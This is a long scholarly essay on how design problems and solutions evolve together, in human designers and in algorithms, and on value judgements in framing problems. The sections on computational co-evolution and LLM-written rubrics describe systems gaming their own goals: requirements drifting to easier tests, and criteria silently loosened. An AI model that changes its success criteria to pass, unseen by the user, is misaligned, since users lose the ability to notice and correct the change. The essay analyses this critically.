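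The groups are so small that removing one designer can change which group scores higher. The solution-driven group produced both the most and the least creative designs. Without designer 3, its average for creativity falls from 5.9 to 5.0, just below the problem-driven group's 5.1. Without designer 4, the problem-driven group's average for overall quality falls from 5.2 to 4.3, below the solution-driven group's 4.6.

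The number of requirements the designers identified bears more directly on co-evolution. Solution-driven designers identified 41 on average, against 36 for problem-driven designers. Kruger and Cross had expected the solution-driven designers to identify few, because they spent so little time on the brief. They suggest that these designers came across requirements while generating solutions. The co-evolution model would predict this, but with only three designers in each group, a difference of five could easily be chance.

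### First ideas

Well before anyone called the process co-evolution, researchers had noticed that designers start from solutions. In the 1970s Jane Darke interviewed architects about how they had designed public housing in Britain. They had seized early on a simple idea or a few objectives, which Darke called the "primary generator", rather than listing the requirements and deriving a form from them. They then learned much about the requirements by working out what was wrong with the first scheme. Darke's evidence is the architects' recollections, and people may remember a project as more orderly than it was.

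Designers can also get stuck on an early idea, which researchers call design fixation. In a well-known 1991 experiment, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup, and first showed some of them an example with a straw. These students were more likely to include a straw in their own designs, even though the instructions ruled it out.

It can be hard to tell fixation from discovery in a transcript. According to Kruger and Cross, a solution-driven designer may reframe the problem to suit an emerging solution. She may have learned something about what the client needs, or she may be redefining success to keep a favourite idea. A coder would record both as a step from solution to problem. In *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, Crilly (2021) connects co-evolution with fixation, a link that most enthusiasts for co-evolution leave out.

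### A kettle and a house

Maher and Tang examined two more sessions to see how closely the way human designers work resembles their algorithm. In one, a third-year student had 40 minutes to design an electric kettle that would be less likely to scald people. While changing the shape of the lid, he noticed that customers had to be able to recognise the kettle as the company's product, so it needed a logo. When he realised that a tall, thin kettle would tip over, he decided he wanted a wide base.

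In these cases the solution did add to the problem, but it changed the job only modestly. The student was mostly improving his design and only sometimes rethinking what it was for. Most of his later requirements came from a list he had made in the first six minutes, which included a safe lid, a large handle and a temperature display. About 70 per cent of the transitions that changed his solution started from how his current design behaved, for example when he thought the kettle looked boring and considered adding colour.

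In the other session, an architect with 30 years' experience designed a house for a painter and a dancer, then explained the work while watching a video of it. Maher and Tang classified 539 statements, 121 about the problem and 418 about the solution. The statements about the problem occurred throughout the session, so this architect was still considering the requirements after starting to design. But an architect can also return to the requirements just to check that a plan meets them.

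### Teams

Designers in team meetings already talk to each other, so researchers don't have to ask them to think aloud. Wiltschnig, Christensen and Ball (2013), in *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, studied team-based design in practice rather than in a laboratory. Co-evolution episodes occurred regularly, and the team leader often started them. The episodes were associated with analogies, people imagining how a design would work, and expressions of uncertainty.

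Wiltschnig and colleagues conclude that co-evolution is the "engine" of creativity in collaborative design. The associations fit this conclusion, but they would also appear if a hard part of the job made people unsure, inventive and willing to reconsider the problem at the same time. Gero and colleagues require problem and solution to influence each other, and they point out that Wiltschnig and colleagues accepted influence in only one direction. The most common type of episode ran from analysing the problem to attempting a solution, so many episodes may have been ordinary problem solving.

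Martinec, Škec and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Problem-Solution Co-Evolution in the Context of Team Conceptual Design Activity*, tested the textbook picture of design in more detail, using eight hypotheses. They analysed recordings of four teams of three final-year engineering students designing a camera mount for a remotely operated balloon. Each team spent 50 minutes thinking of ideas and, after some individual work, another 50 minutes reviewing them and settling on a concept. The researchers classified each relevant remark as analysis (understanding something better), synthesis (adding something new) or evaluation (judging something), and noted whether it was about the problem or a solution.

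| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More analysis goes with more talk about the problem | The opposite |
| More synthesis goes with more talk about solutions | The opposite |
| More evaluation goes with more talk about solutions | Supported |
| Synthesis is the most likely step after analysis | Supported |
| Evaluation is the most likely step after synthesis | Not supported; analysis was most likely |
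| Synthesis is the most likely step after evaluation | Not supported; analysis was about as likely |
| New problem items more often follow talk about solutions | Supported for both meetings together, but not for the ideas meeting alone |
| New solutions more often follow talk about the problem | Not supported; they more often followed talk about solutions |

The teams clearly did not move in order from analysis to synthesis to evaluation. The first three results are less secure, because the correlations disappear when the researchers analyze either meeting separately.

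The most important result for co-evolution concerns new problem items, such as requirements and constraints. It gives little support to the idea that solutions bring new requirements to light. In the review meeting, an average of 88 per cent of new problem items came directly after a remark about a solution, based on the study's figures for each third of the meeting. But 88 per cent of all remarks in that meeting were about solutions, so chance alone would produce about the same result. In the ideas meeting, 63 per cent of remarks were about solutions, but only 39 per cent of new problem items came directly after one. The students in that meeting therefore found new requirements mainly when they were already discussing requirements.

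That doesn't rule out a slower influence, since a sketch might make someone think of a requirement ten minutes later. Martinec and colleagues describe the sequences they counted as only potential episodes of co-evolution, because two neighbouring remarks may be unrelated.

They also tracked when new items appeared. New problem items appeared steadily through most of the ideas meeting, became less frequent towards the end, and almost stopped during the review, while new solutions kept coming. If projects generally go this way, a client could leave the requirements open while the team looks for ideas, then fix most of the requirements before the team develops one of those ideas. However, these students had no client to show the concept to, and a client might well have reopened the problem.

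Gero and colleagues found a different pattern in a one-hour session in which three professional engineers designed a future entertainment system. Co-evolution came in spurts, and some of it occurred near the end. The researchers counted only new ideas. Counting every shift of attention between problem and solution would have overestimated the number of co-evolution events by almost 50 per cent. Even with the stricter count, they had to assume that when one new idea directly follows another, the earlier idea influenced the later one.

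Diaries and interviews can cover longer projects than a recorded session can. In 2025 Paul Parsons and Prakash Shukla used both, along with design exercises, to study eleven experienced designers of data visualisations. The designers described rethinking the problem when they met new constraints or when an idea failed. This suggests that the pattern also occurs outside the design of physical products, though the evidence relies on designers' own accounts of their thinking.

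### Who decides what counts as the problem?

All the counts depend on how coders decide whether a remark concerns the problem or the solution. The distinction can be subtle. Under Maher and Tang's coding rules for the house, a remark about what the architect is "going to need" to put into the house is part of the problem, but the same remark without the word "need" is part of the solution. Coders can learn to apply such a rule consistently, and those who worked with Martinec and colleagues agreed well. But their agreement shows only that they followed the same rule, not that designers' thoughts come in two kinds.

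Crilly questions the distinction between problem and solution and defines both in relative terms. In the train brief, collecting newspapers separately is a solution for someone worried about overflowing bins, but it is the problem for the person who has to design the rack. The rack then becomes a problem for whoever has to mould it in plastic. Whether a new idea crosses from one space to the other therefore depends on where the researcher sets the boundary between them. Gero and colleagues similarly note that a change within a single category can turn out, on a finer analysis, to be a change between two.

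Crilly proposes in *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part II)* that researchers also ask what co-evolves besides, or instead of, problems and solutions. Gero and colleagues tried this by tracing how the three engineers influenced one another. One engineer made only about half as many remarks as either of the other two, but was an important source of changes in their ideas. This analysis doesn't require anyone to decide which remarks are about the problem.

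Most researchers still work with the older division between a problem space and a solution space. *Problem-solution co-evolution research in the DRS conference community (2001-2025)* (Biskjaer, Halskov and de Rooij, 2026) reviewed sixteen papers from the Design Research Society's conferences and found that the papers treat the two spaces as distinct and interdependent. Many studies may therefore have found two interacting spaces partly because they assumed there were two.

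Crilly's criticism makes it hard to compare totals from different studies, but researchers can still ask the simpler question of whether work on the design led anyone to want the client's brief changed. It did for designer 3, who asked to discuss his version of the job with the railway. The newspaper idea required no such discussion, because a place to put newspapers is still part of a litter disposal system.

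### Does changing the problem help?

These studies make it reasonable to believe that designers often revise the problem while they work on solutions, especially early in a project, but they don't show that designers have to. Dorst and Cross, for example, chose an assignment that called for designers to integrate many different considerations, and left them free to interpret it. None of the studies compared a group that had to settle its requirements first and keep to them with a group that could change them. Martinec and colleagues say that the textbook procedure does not work well for ill-defined problems, especially for teams. But their students did not follow that procedure, so the study can't show how well it would have worked for them.

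The evidence that co-evolution improves designs is weaker still. Dorst and Cross did not test whether designers whose problem changed more got higher marks from the judges. They cite Henri Christiaans's finding that students who spent more time defining and understanding the problem were better able to produce a creative result, but this also fits the view that designers should state the problem first. Ye, Frens and Hu (2025), in *Beyond Divergence*, argue that the way teams explore together reflects the trajectory of design success, and say the matter needs further study. *Designing in complexity* says researchers have done little to explain how tentative solutions help designers explore a problem. Without such an explanation, it is hard to know when a client should encourage designers to reopen a brief and when to stop them.

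Creativity is also a doubtful measure of whether a change to the problem was a good one. A design may look original because its author has solved a problem that the client doesn't have. Designer 3's concept scored 7.6 for creativity but 5.4 for business aspects, below the average of 6.1. The judges were design teachers working from redrawn sketches. Nobody asked the railway whether it wanted to pay for a larger job than the one in its brief, or asked the cleaners whether they would have preferred a bin that was easier to empty.

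## Can a computer revise its own problem?

Designer 3 enlarged the litter problem and then asked to discuss it with the railway. Computer programs have been able to revise their own requirements since the mid-1990s, but they cannot have such a discussion, so their programmers have to supply some other check on whether the new problem is worth solving.

### Two populations

Mary Lou Maher and Josiah Poon started from the genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. The program stores each candidate design as a string of values, called its genotype. It scores every design with a fitness function, keeps the better ones, combines parts of their strings (crossover), makes a few random changes (mutation), and scores the new generation.

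Poon, in *Problem Solving*, gives the example of a truss with ten bars, each of which can have any of 42 standard cross-sections. That allows about 17 quadrillion trusses, but the problem never changes, because the program always searches for the lightest truss that keeps stress and movement within set limits. Poon considered house design different, because clients have second thoughts when they see the architect's interim plans.

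Maher and Poon (1996), in *Modeling Design Exploration as Co-Evolution*, presented a search in which the requirements change as well as the designs. Poon and Maher and Tang later set out the algorithm, which in outline runs:

1. Create a population of requirements and a population of designs.
2. Derive a fitness function from the current requirements, and use it to score the designs.
3. Breed and score new designs until the population has almost stopped changing.
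4. Stop if the search has met its stopping condition.
5. Otherwise, derive a fitness function from the current designs, use it to breed new requirements in the same way, and return to step 2.

The program can also pass variables between the populations, so a feature that first appears in a design can become a requirement.

Poon ends each phase of the search by comparing genotypes. An ordinary genetic algorithm can stop when the best score no longer rises, but here the requirements change, and scores under the old and new requirements measure different things. The program keeps a bank of the features that have appeared so far, and moves on when new generations add hardly any to it. The whole search ends after a fixed number of cycles, or when the program can't produce a new fitness function. Maher and Tang add that the search can't end straight after the requirements change, because there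 may be no design to match the new ones. These rules detect when the search has stopped producing anything new, which can happen while its results are still poor.

In an earlier variant, Maher and Poon put a design and its fitness function into the same genotype (*Co-evolution of the fitness function and design solution for design exploration*, 1995). The program scores each design with the function attached to it, and crossover changes both. They illustrated this with a braced frame panel, part of a building's structure.

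Maher and Tang did not think that people design by crossover and mutation. The architect they studied spent about eleven statements at a time on the solution and about three on the problem, whereas their program usually gives equal time to its populations of problems and solutions. They thought computers were better at examining many designs and people were better at reasoning about a few.

### Choosing a bus shelter

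An invented example shows how the search behaves. A town is choosing among four bus shelters and has marked each out of 10 for cheapness, protection from rain and ease of cleaning. It has three possible weightings of these criteria. In that order, the cost weighting gives them 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the rain weighting 20, 70 and 10, and the cleaning weighting 20, 20 and 60.

| Shelter | Marks (cheapness, rain, cleaning) | Cost weighting | Rain weighting | Cleaning weighting |
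|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open canopy | 9, 2, 6 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Canopy with back wall | 6, 5, 5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Glass shelter | 3, 9, 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Wooden hut | 5, 7, 2 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 3.6 |

The canopy's 7.3, for example, is 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 6. For brevity, the example leaves out breeding and keeps all four shelters available throughout.

The programmer still has to decide how to use the designs to score the requirements. If she wants the program to look for faults, she can have it always move to the weighting of requirements under which the current best design does worst.

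- Round 1: The program starts with the cost weighting. The canopy wins with 7.3 and the glass shelter comes last with 4.5. The canopy does worst under the rain weighting (3.8), so the program adopts that.
- Round 2: The glass shelter now wins with 7.5 and the canopy comes last. The glass shelter does worst under the cost weighting (4.5).
- Round 3: The program has already used the cost weighting, so it stops with the glass shelter and the rain weighting.

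The program now chooses the shelter it first rejected, and the town may be glad, because nobody had thought about passengers standing under a canopy in the wind. But if the program starts with the rain weighting, the same rule moves it from the glass shelter to the canopy, and it stops there. The result depends on the starting point, and nothing in the program favours one starting point over the other.

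### Requirements that drift

Now suppose the programmer wants to avoid an impossible brief and so prefers requirements that the designs can meet. The program then switches to the weighting under which the current winner scores highest. It starts with the cleaning weighting, and the glass shelter wins with 6.0. The same shelter scores 7.5 under the rain weighting, so the program adopts that and stops. The score has risen by a quarter although the shelter hasn't changed, and the brief now gives priority to keeping dry instead of the easy cleaning the town asked for.

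If the program could set the weights freely, it would put all the weight on rain and score the glass shelter at 9. If it could invent requirements, the only requirement might be a roof, and all four shelters would get full marks. The variant with a single genotype can drift in the same way, because a design can raise its score either by improving or by acquiring an easier test.

Sometimes people want a computer to switch to an easier goal. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta) describes agents that replace a goal they can't achieve with a similar one they can. A robot sent for oranges might sensibly bring a different fruit if it finds none, but somebody has to decide which substitutes are close enough.

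One way to prevent drift is to keep some test outside the part of the problem that changes. In *Improving Pareto Optimal Designs Using Genetic Algorithms*, Gero and Louis let the formulation of a problem evolve to improve performance on given criteria. A program of this kind might relax the maximum width of the bus shelter if a wider one kept passengers drier for the same money, but it could not drop the criterion of keeping them dry.

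Poon describes a crossword program by Maher and Wu that works in a similar way. It starts with an empty grid and changes both the words and the layout. But its goal is always a crossword with the highest score, and with that score as close as possible to the maximum the crossword could reach.

Co-evolution in nature also has an outside test, since a flower and the hummingbird that pollinates it both have to survive, whereas a computer discards a trivial requirement only if a programmer arranges for it to. Design researchers borrowed the word "co-evolution" from biology, but as Crilly observes in *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part II)*, they have lost touch with the analogy.

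A fixed test has a drawback, however. If the town never lets the program change the cost weighting, it gets the canopy. The town needs some way to change its mind for a good reason, such as residents looking at a drawing of the canopy and realising that they would get wet. They might then choose the same rain weighting as the fault-finding program, but for a better reason. The program chose it because the canopy scored badly under it, and the canopy would also score badly under many weightings that nobody should adopt.

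### Surprise and curiosity

Twenty years after the first co-evolutionary programs, Maher and Kazjon Grace used surprise as a different source of new goals. *Surprise-Triggered Reformulation of Design Goals* (Grace and Maher, 2016) describes a system that uses existing designs to build a probabilistic model of what to expect, then measures how unexpected each new design is. When a design is surprising, the system adopts the goal of exploring similar designs. Grace and Maher tried this on recipes. For instance, if chocolate appeared in many of the desserts the system had seen but almost none of the stews, a chocolate stew might lead it to work on savoury dishes with chocolate.

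This avoids drift towards goals that are easy to satisfy, because the new goal leads away from what the system already does. Surprise is a good reason to try a dish, but somebody still has to taste it, because a bad combination such as stew with custard might be just as surprising as a good one.

Surprise can also be a poor guide to learning. Static on a television screen is always unpredictable, but nobody learns much from watching it. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), research on computational curiosity shifted its focus from what surprises an agent to what the agent is coming to understand. The paper identifies four ingredients of curiosity: the agent has a model that predicts its environment, updates the model as it acts, gets a reward when the system improves, and chooses its actions based on that reward. An agent built this way would stop watching static, but it might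 still spend its time learning something of no use to anyone.

### Programs that invent their own tasks

Other researchers wanted programs that never run out of problems. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, paired simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. The program trains each walker on its own course and periodically makes altered copies of courses that their walkers have learned to handle. It keeps only new courses that are neither too hard for all the walkers nor too easy (*AI-GAs*, 2019). If a walker from another course does better on a course than its current walker, a copy of the better walker replaces the current one.

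Through these transfers, a skill learned on one course can help on another. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), a later study that used POET, reports that transfers helped the original walkers learn gaits they would not otherwise have found. The difficulty rule also prevents the simplest form of drift, since POET discards a flat, empty course that every walker can cross.

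But POET changes only part of the problem. The courses it generated could differ in little except the roughness of the ground and the size of gaps and obstacles, and it never revised the criterion for success, which was always getting across.

Later systems widened the range of tasks. In 2023 Jenny Zhang and colleagues added a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to invent programming tasks as well as solve them, and rewarded it for inventing tasks that it solved sometimes but not always. Both systems kept an outside test. Zhang's used a language model's knowledge of human interests, and Zhao's used a separate program that ran the code to check the answers.

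### Can language models help people reframe?

A language model can propose a new frame in words, without anyone listing the possible weightings first. To see whether this helps designers, Shin and colleagues ran an experiment in August 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They analysed the work of 280 people with design experience, whom they had assigned at random to four conditions:

| Condition | People | How they worked |
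|---|---|---|
| Manual | 62 | Reframed the problem without AI |
| Direct | 72 | Pressed a button to get complete frames, then used or changed them |
| Structured | 88 | Also got intermediate material, such as stakeholders and themes, following a nine-step method by Dorst |
| Free-form | 58 | Chatted with ChatGPT however they liked |

Each participant worked on one of three problems. In one, office workers who value eating lunch together can no longer agree on a restaurant because there are now so many of them. Participants wrote two frames in a format based on Dorst's, then chose their favorite. Fifteen people who had done well on a quiz about reframing rated these frames for novelty and usefulness without knowing which condition each came from.

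The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between working with GPT-4o and working without it, or between any two of the four conditions. Participants' sense of control and ownership did not differ significantly either. Of the 218 people who used the model, 93 reported difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel. On the lunch problem, one wrote that the model "doesn't understand 'why' the lunchtime culture is important".

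Shin and colleagues conclude that language models don't help with reframing, but their data don't support so strong a claim. They had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but could have missed a small one. They also report that the model widened the gap between experts and novices, because experts who used it wrote more novel frames than novices who used it. They found no such gap among people working alone, but only 18 of those people were experts, so they could easily have missed one.

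The experiment is also out of date as a test of what AI can do, because GPT-4o is several generations behind the models of late 2026. None of the conditions tested the model alone. The experiment would be worth repeating with a current model and with judges who have to live with the result. One frame in the study treated the growth of the staff as an opportunity and suggested that people eat at their desks and talk over Zoom. The judges found this novel but not useful. It removes the argument about restaurants, much as asking only for a roof removes the argument about bus shelters.

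### Criteria from differences between attempts

Newer research gives language models the narrower job of writing a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, after seeing several attempts at it. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this for spreadsheets. A rubric that a model writes from the task description alone can miss faults that become obvious in the attempts.

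Their invented example is a request to add a "Total" column to one sheet without changing the others. One attempt uses formulas. Another pastes in the same numbers as constants, so the totals won't update if somebody edits the sales figures. A rubric that checks only for correct totals gives both the same grade. RubricCraft compares the attempts, finds a difference that no criterion covers, and adds a criterion for it. It also rewrites criteria that are unfair or too vague to apply, then grades again with the revised rubric. When every attempt passes a criterion, RubricCraft flags the criterion but doesn't automatically delete it, because it may be something good work must always satisfy, such as a safety requirement.

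Hasanbeig and colleagues compare their method, RubricCraft, to the way people's criteria drift as they grade, but it uses differences between attempts in place of a person's grades. They tested it on 259 spreadsheet tasks, with attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80 per cent of the target cells matched a reference answer. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5 per cent of the wrong outputs, while rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original workbook passed 42.6 per cent.

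Comparing attempts contributed little to this improvement. In a separate comparison on GPT-6 Astra's outputs, RubricCraft's first drafts passed 32.7 per cent of the wrong outputs. Its finished rubrics, which had been repaired using a single model's attempts, passed 32.1 per cent, which is not a measurable difference. The drafts were already better than the simple rubrics because the model that wrote them had better instructions and had access to the differences between the reference answer and the original workbook.

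Repairs based on attempts from all three models are a better test of the idea. They changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that the single-model version had accepted unchanged. AI reviewers checked 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 better, 4 worse and 4 neutral. The reviewers also found that the reference answer was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so comparing attempts can expose mistakes in the reference answer as well as gaps in the rubric.

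However, the rubrics repaired this way passed 40.6 per cent of the GPT-6 Astra outputs that were wrong according to the reference, more than the unrepaired drafts did. Some of those outputs were probably right and the reference wrong. But some repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, because comparing attempts can't reveal a fault they all share. This is the same drift as in the bus shelter example.

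Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use a different outside test. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and calculate, for each criterion:

edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

A criterion's edge is the share of the stronger model's answers that pass it minus the share of the weaker model's answers that do. If four of five answers from the stronger model and one of three from the weaker model pass, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, and the criterion appears to reward quality. The program deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10. Agreement between its rubrics' rankings of answers and those of experts' rubrics was 9 per cent higher than for the best rival method. Using the edge this way assumes that the stronger model usually gives better answers. If stronger models also tended to write longer answers, a criterion that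 rewarded length would have a positive edge too.

### A reason to adopt the new criterion

In the spreadsheet example, Hasanbeig and colleagues think the person who asked for totals plainly wants them to update, and she probably does. But if she were sending an auditor a record of last quarter's sales, she might want numbers that can't change. Comparing the attempts reveals a choice between formulas and constants, and which is right depends on what she wants the spreadsheet for.

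A modern language model is in a much better position here than the programs of the 1990s. It has learned from a lot of writing by spreadsheet users, so it can often predict what she would say, and a good prediction is a reason to adopt a criterion provisionally. It could also have predicted that passengers would object to a canopy that lets in the rain. Such a prediction can be wrong, and the person it concerns can correct it only if she finds out the criterion has changed.

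## Is choosing how to frame a problem a choice of values?

When an AI model changes the criterion for a spreadsheet, the user has reason to care because the new criterion may serve her less well. Many design theorists argue more broadly that anyone who chooses how to state a problem makes a value judgement, whether or not they notice. If they are right, engineers can't avoid questions of value by sticking to technical work, because that work includes stating the problem.

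Suppose a university wants to make good use of $20,000 a year in student aid. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, quote a journalist's account of two ways to spend it. The university could pay the full tuition of one student who needs the money, or offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four would each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in 4 × 4 × $15,000 = $240,000 over four years. An analyst can check this sum and estimate how many wealthier students would accept, but her figures don't show whether the aid is meant to help poor students or to raise revenue.

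The general argument runs:

1. A brief usually allows several formulations of the problem.
2. These formulations differ in whose interests they serve and which outcomes they count.
3. Technical facts do not select one of them.
4. So whoever selects one makes a value judgement.

The first two premises are often true. In the litter study, the brief named four groups with a stake in the bins and didn't rank them. The third premise is too strong. Facts can rule out a formulation if it requires something nobody can measure, and they can show that one formulation serves a stated aim better than another. But the argument still works with the weaker premise that the facts often don't narrow the choice to one formulation.

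### An "ought" at every step

Rittel, in *On the Planning Crisis* (1972), supported the third premise by looking at how planners reason. Each step of a plan ends in an instruction to do something, and he held that no instruction follows from expertise alone. It also needs a premise about what ought to be the case. He gave the example of a company that delivers prefabricated building parts by truck. The height of the lowest underpass in the area is a fact, but treating it as a limit on the height of a loaded truck involves a decision not to pay to have the underpass raised or fly the parts over it by helicopter.

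Rittel thought that planners had no special authority over these "ought" premises. He wrote of a "symmetry of ignorance" among the people involved in a wicked problem, and advised planners to ask the people the plan would affect. He admitted to some deliberate exaggeration, and the claim would be false if applied to all knowledge, since an engineer knows much better than the neighbours whether a raised underpass will stand up. But his argument depends only on equality in judgements of value, such as whether taller building parts are worth a year of roadworks, and the engineer doesn't know that better than the neighbours do.

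Schön and Martin Rein later applied the idea of framing to public policy. In *Frame Reflection* (1994), they ask why controversies over abortion, welfare and poverty are so hard to settle, and propose reframing them where appeals to fact have failed. People also ignore evidence out of loyalty or distrust, so a stubborn dispute isn't necessarily a disagreement about values. But independent experts may not be able to settle it either. *Frame multiplicity and policy fiascoes* reports that policy analysts with different analytical frames explain the same kind of failure very differently, and so blame different people and draw different lessons.

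Rein later pointed out in *Primary and secondary reframing* that moving a task from one policy field to another can also reframe it. A school that takes on feeding poor children, for instance, will probably feed only its own pupils, and only in term time. Something similar can happen when a company gives a business problem to data scientists.

### How a car-loan project chose its target

Passi and Barocas studied such a case at a large American company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and interviewed staff. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

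Nobody had a settled definition of lead quality. Some of the staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and took this to mean that the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.

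The data scientists then found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. They urged the business team to collect this information while both teams looked for a substitute. Dealers relied heavily on credit scores, but CarCorp could not legally get exact scores without people's consent. It had rough score ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from different firms and overlapped. For example, one firm might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan, so the team simplified the task again and tried to predict only whether each person's score was above or below 500.

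Even this proved too hard, because many people fell in the range 476–525, where the model did little better than a coin toss. Free tax data didn't improve it, and the team decided not to pay for better data. Two months later the company halted the project. A business analyst said that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset captures. That explains why the team could not sort people by credit score, but doing so had not been the original aim.

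The two main formulations would have treated borrowers differently. If one dealer would probably finance a woman with a score of 480, matching would send her details to that dealer. The cut-off would class her as a bad lead, and perhaps no dealer would ever hear of her. Matching therefore looks fairer, but it learns from dealers' past decisions and would also repeat any prejudice in them. The cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they would otherwise have passed over. Passi and Barocas don't think either formulation is clearly fairer. The answer depends on whether one cares more about borrowers' chances of a loan or about correcting dealers' biases.

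The staff never debated the choice in these terms. They changed the target because of missing data, cost and the needs of the business. The missing data ruled out matching for the time being, but it didn't show that the cut-off was acceptable, since CarCorp could have waited for dealers to supply more data or stopped the project. Passi and Barocas could only infer the effects on borrowers, because the team never got a model that worked.

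*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats what to predict, from which inputs, and for which population as the main decisions in formulating a prediction problem. It suggests testing whether a proposed target predicts other related outcomes. CarCorp could have checked how often people with scores below 500 got loans from the dealers who shared their decisions. If many did, the cut-off was a poor way to find people whom dealers would finance. But no such test could show whether CarCorp should have been aiming to please dealers.

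### Taste, cost and ethics

A value judgement need not be ethical. The architect Ben Sweeting (2018), in *Wicked Problems in Design and Ethics*, points out that designers can often choose a roofing material or a structural system freely as long as it works. Some choices depend on taste and others on cost. Rittel's trucking company presumably ruled out helicopters because they were too expensive. Weighing money against taller building parts is a value judgement, but few people would call it a moral one.

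One reasonable test is whether somebody affected by the choice could fairly complain about it. The woman with a score of 480 could complain that CarCorp had hidden her from a dealer who would have lent to her. Nobody has a similar complaint about the missing helicopter. The test doesn't give a sharp boundary. As Sweeting says, even a choice of roofing can have much wider implications, for example if the cheaper material comes from a polluting factory. So the argument shows that choosing a formulation is sometimes an ethical choice, though not that every engineering decision is one, and engineers may not know at the time which choices are ethical.

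### Can the engineer leave the choice to someone else?

Even when a formulation must be chosen on ethical grounds, someone other than the engineer could choose it. Philosophers of science argued about a similar division of labour in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner credited earlier versions of the argument to several people, including Churchman, who later introduced wicked problems to management scientists, and Ackoff, who told the elevator story.

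Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet might give to a pet monkey. Suppose p is the probability that the vaccine is free of live virus, b is the benefit of using it if it is, and h is the harm if it isn't. Using it is worthwhile on average if

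p × b > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (b + h).

Suppose, using invented figures, that b is 1 for both patients, and h is 999 for the child and 9 for the monkey. The doctor then needs the probability that the vaccine is safe to be above 0.999, while the vet needs it to be above only 0.9. If the scientist reports 0.99, the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply called the vaccine safe or unsafe would mislead one of them.

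Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and so has decided that her evidence for this figure is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also conceded that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching probabilities to them.

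Jeffrey's division of labour is still often workable, because the judgement involved in calling a probability 0.99 rather than 0.98 is usually much less controversial than a decision to inject a child. The division works less well when people need a simpler answer. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. If a minister wants to hear only "safe" or "unsafe", for example, the adviser has to choose the threshold herself.

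Designers face a further difficulty because, unlike Jeffrey's scientist, who already knows which hypothesis to investigate, they must also decide what to ask. If CarCorp had given dealers the probability that each person's score was above 500 and let them decide how to use it, the team would still have chosen the 500 threshold. To leave that choice to others as well, the team would have had to offer several possible targets and explain whom each would favour. Engineers can do this, but it is much more work than reporting a probability.

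### Three kinds of separation

People who want to keep engineering apart from ethics may have any of three arrangements in mind:

- **Separation in time:** people settle the values first, and engineers then work towards them.
- **Separation in roles:** some people decide questions of value and others do the engineering, though they may consult each other throughout.
- **Separation in logic:** people keep value statements distinct from factual ones, whoever makes them and whenever they do so.

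When a council meets its engineers every week, value judgments and factual judgments are made by different people but over the same period. Somebody designing her own house makes both kinds of judgment herself, often together, but she can still distinguish "I want sunlight at breakfast" from "this window faces east".

Co-evolution undermines separation in time the most. Rudner reports that defenders of value-free science commonly argue that choosing a problem involves values but happens before the scientific work begins. This argument fails when the problem changes during the work, as it did when CarCorp's teams found that they lacked the dealers' decisions. How much of the separation is lost depends on the project. Before anyone draws a tunnel, a council can decide that the tunnel must be lawful and cost less than $200 million, and those requirements may well last. But the council also needs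 a way to add later questions, such as the one about fumes.

The roles can stay separate if engineers bring new questions of value back to the people with authority to answer them. This takes time, and nobody can refer every small decision to a council. Somebody also has to notice that a question of value has come up. A data scientist sees overlapping credit ranges as untidy data, while someone thinking about borrowers might see that tidying them into two groups affects who hears about a loan. Rittel warned that nobody can work out from a finished plan which "ought" premises went into it, so a council that sees only the result may never learn that there was a choice. Engineers therefore need enough moral awareness to raise the question, or other people need to follow the work closely, but neither arrangement requires engineers to have the final say.

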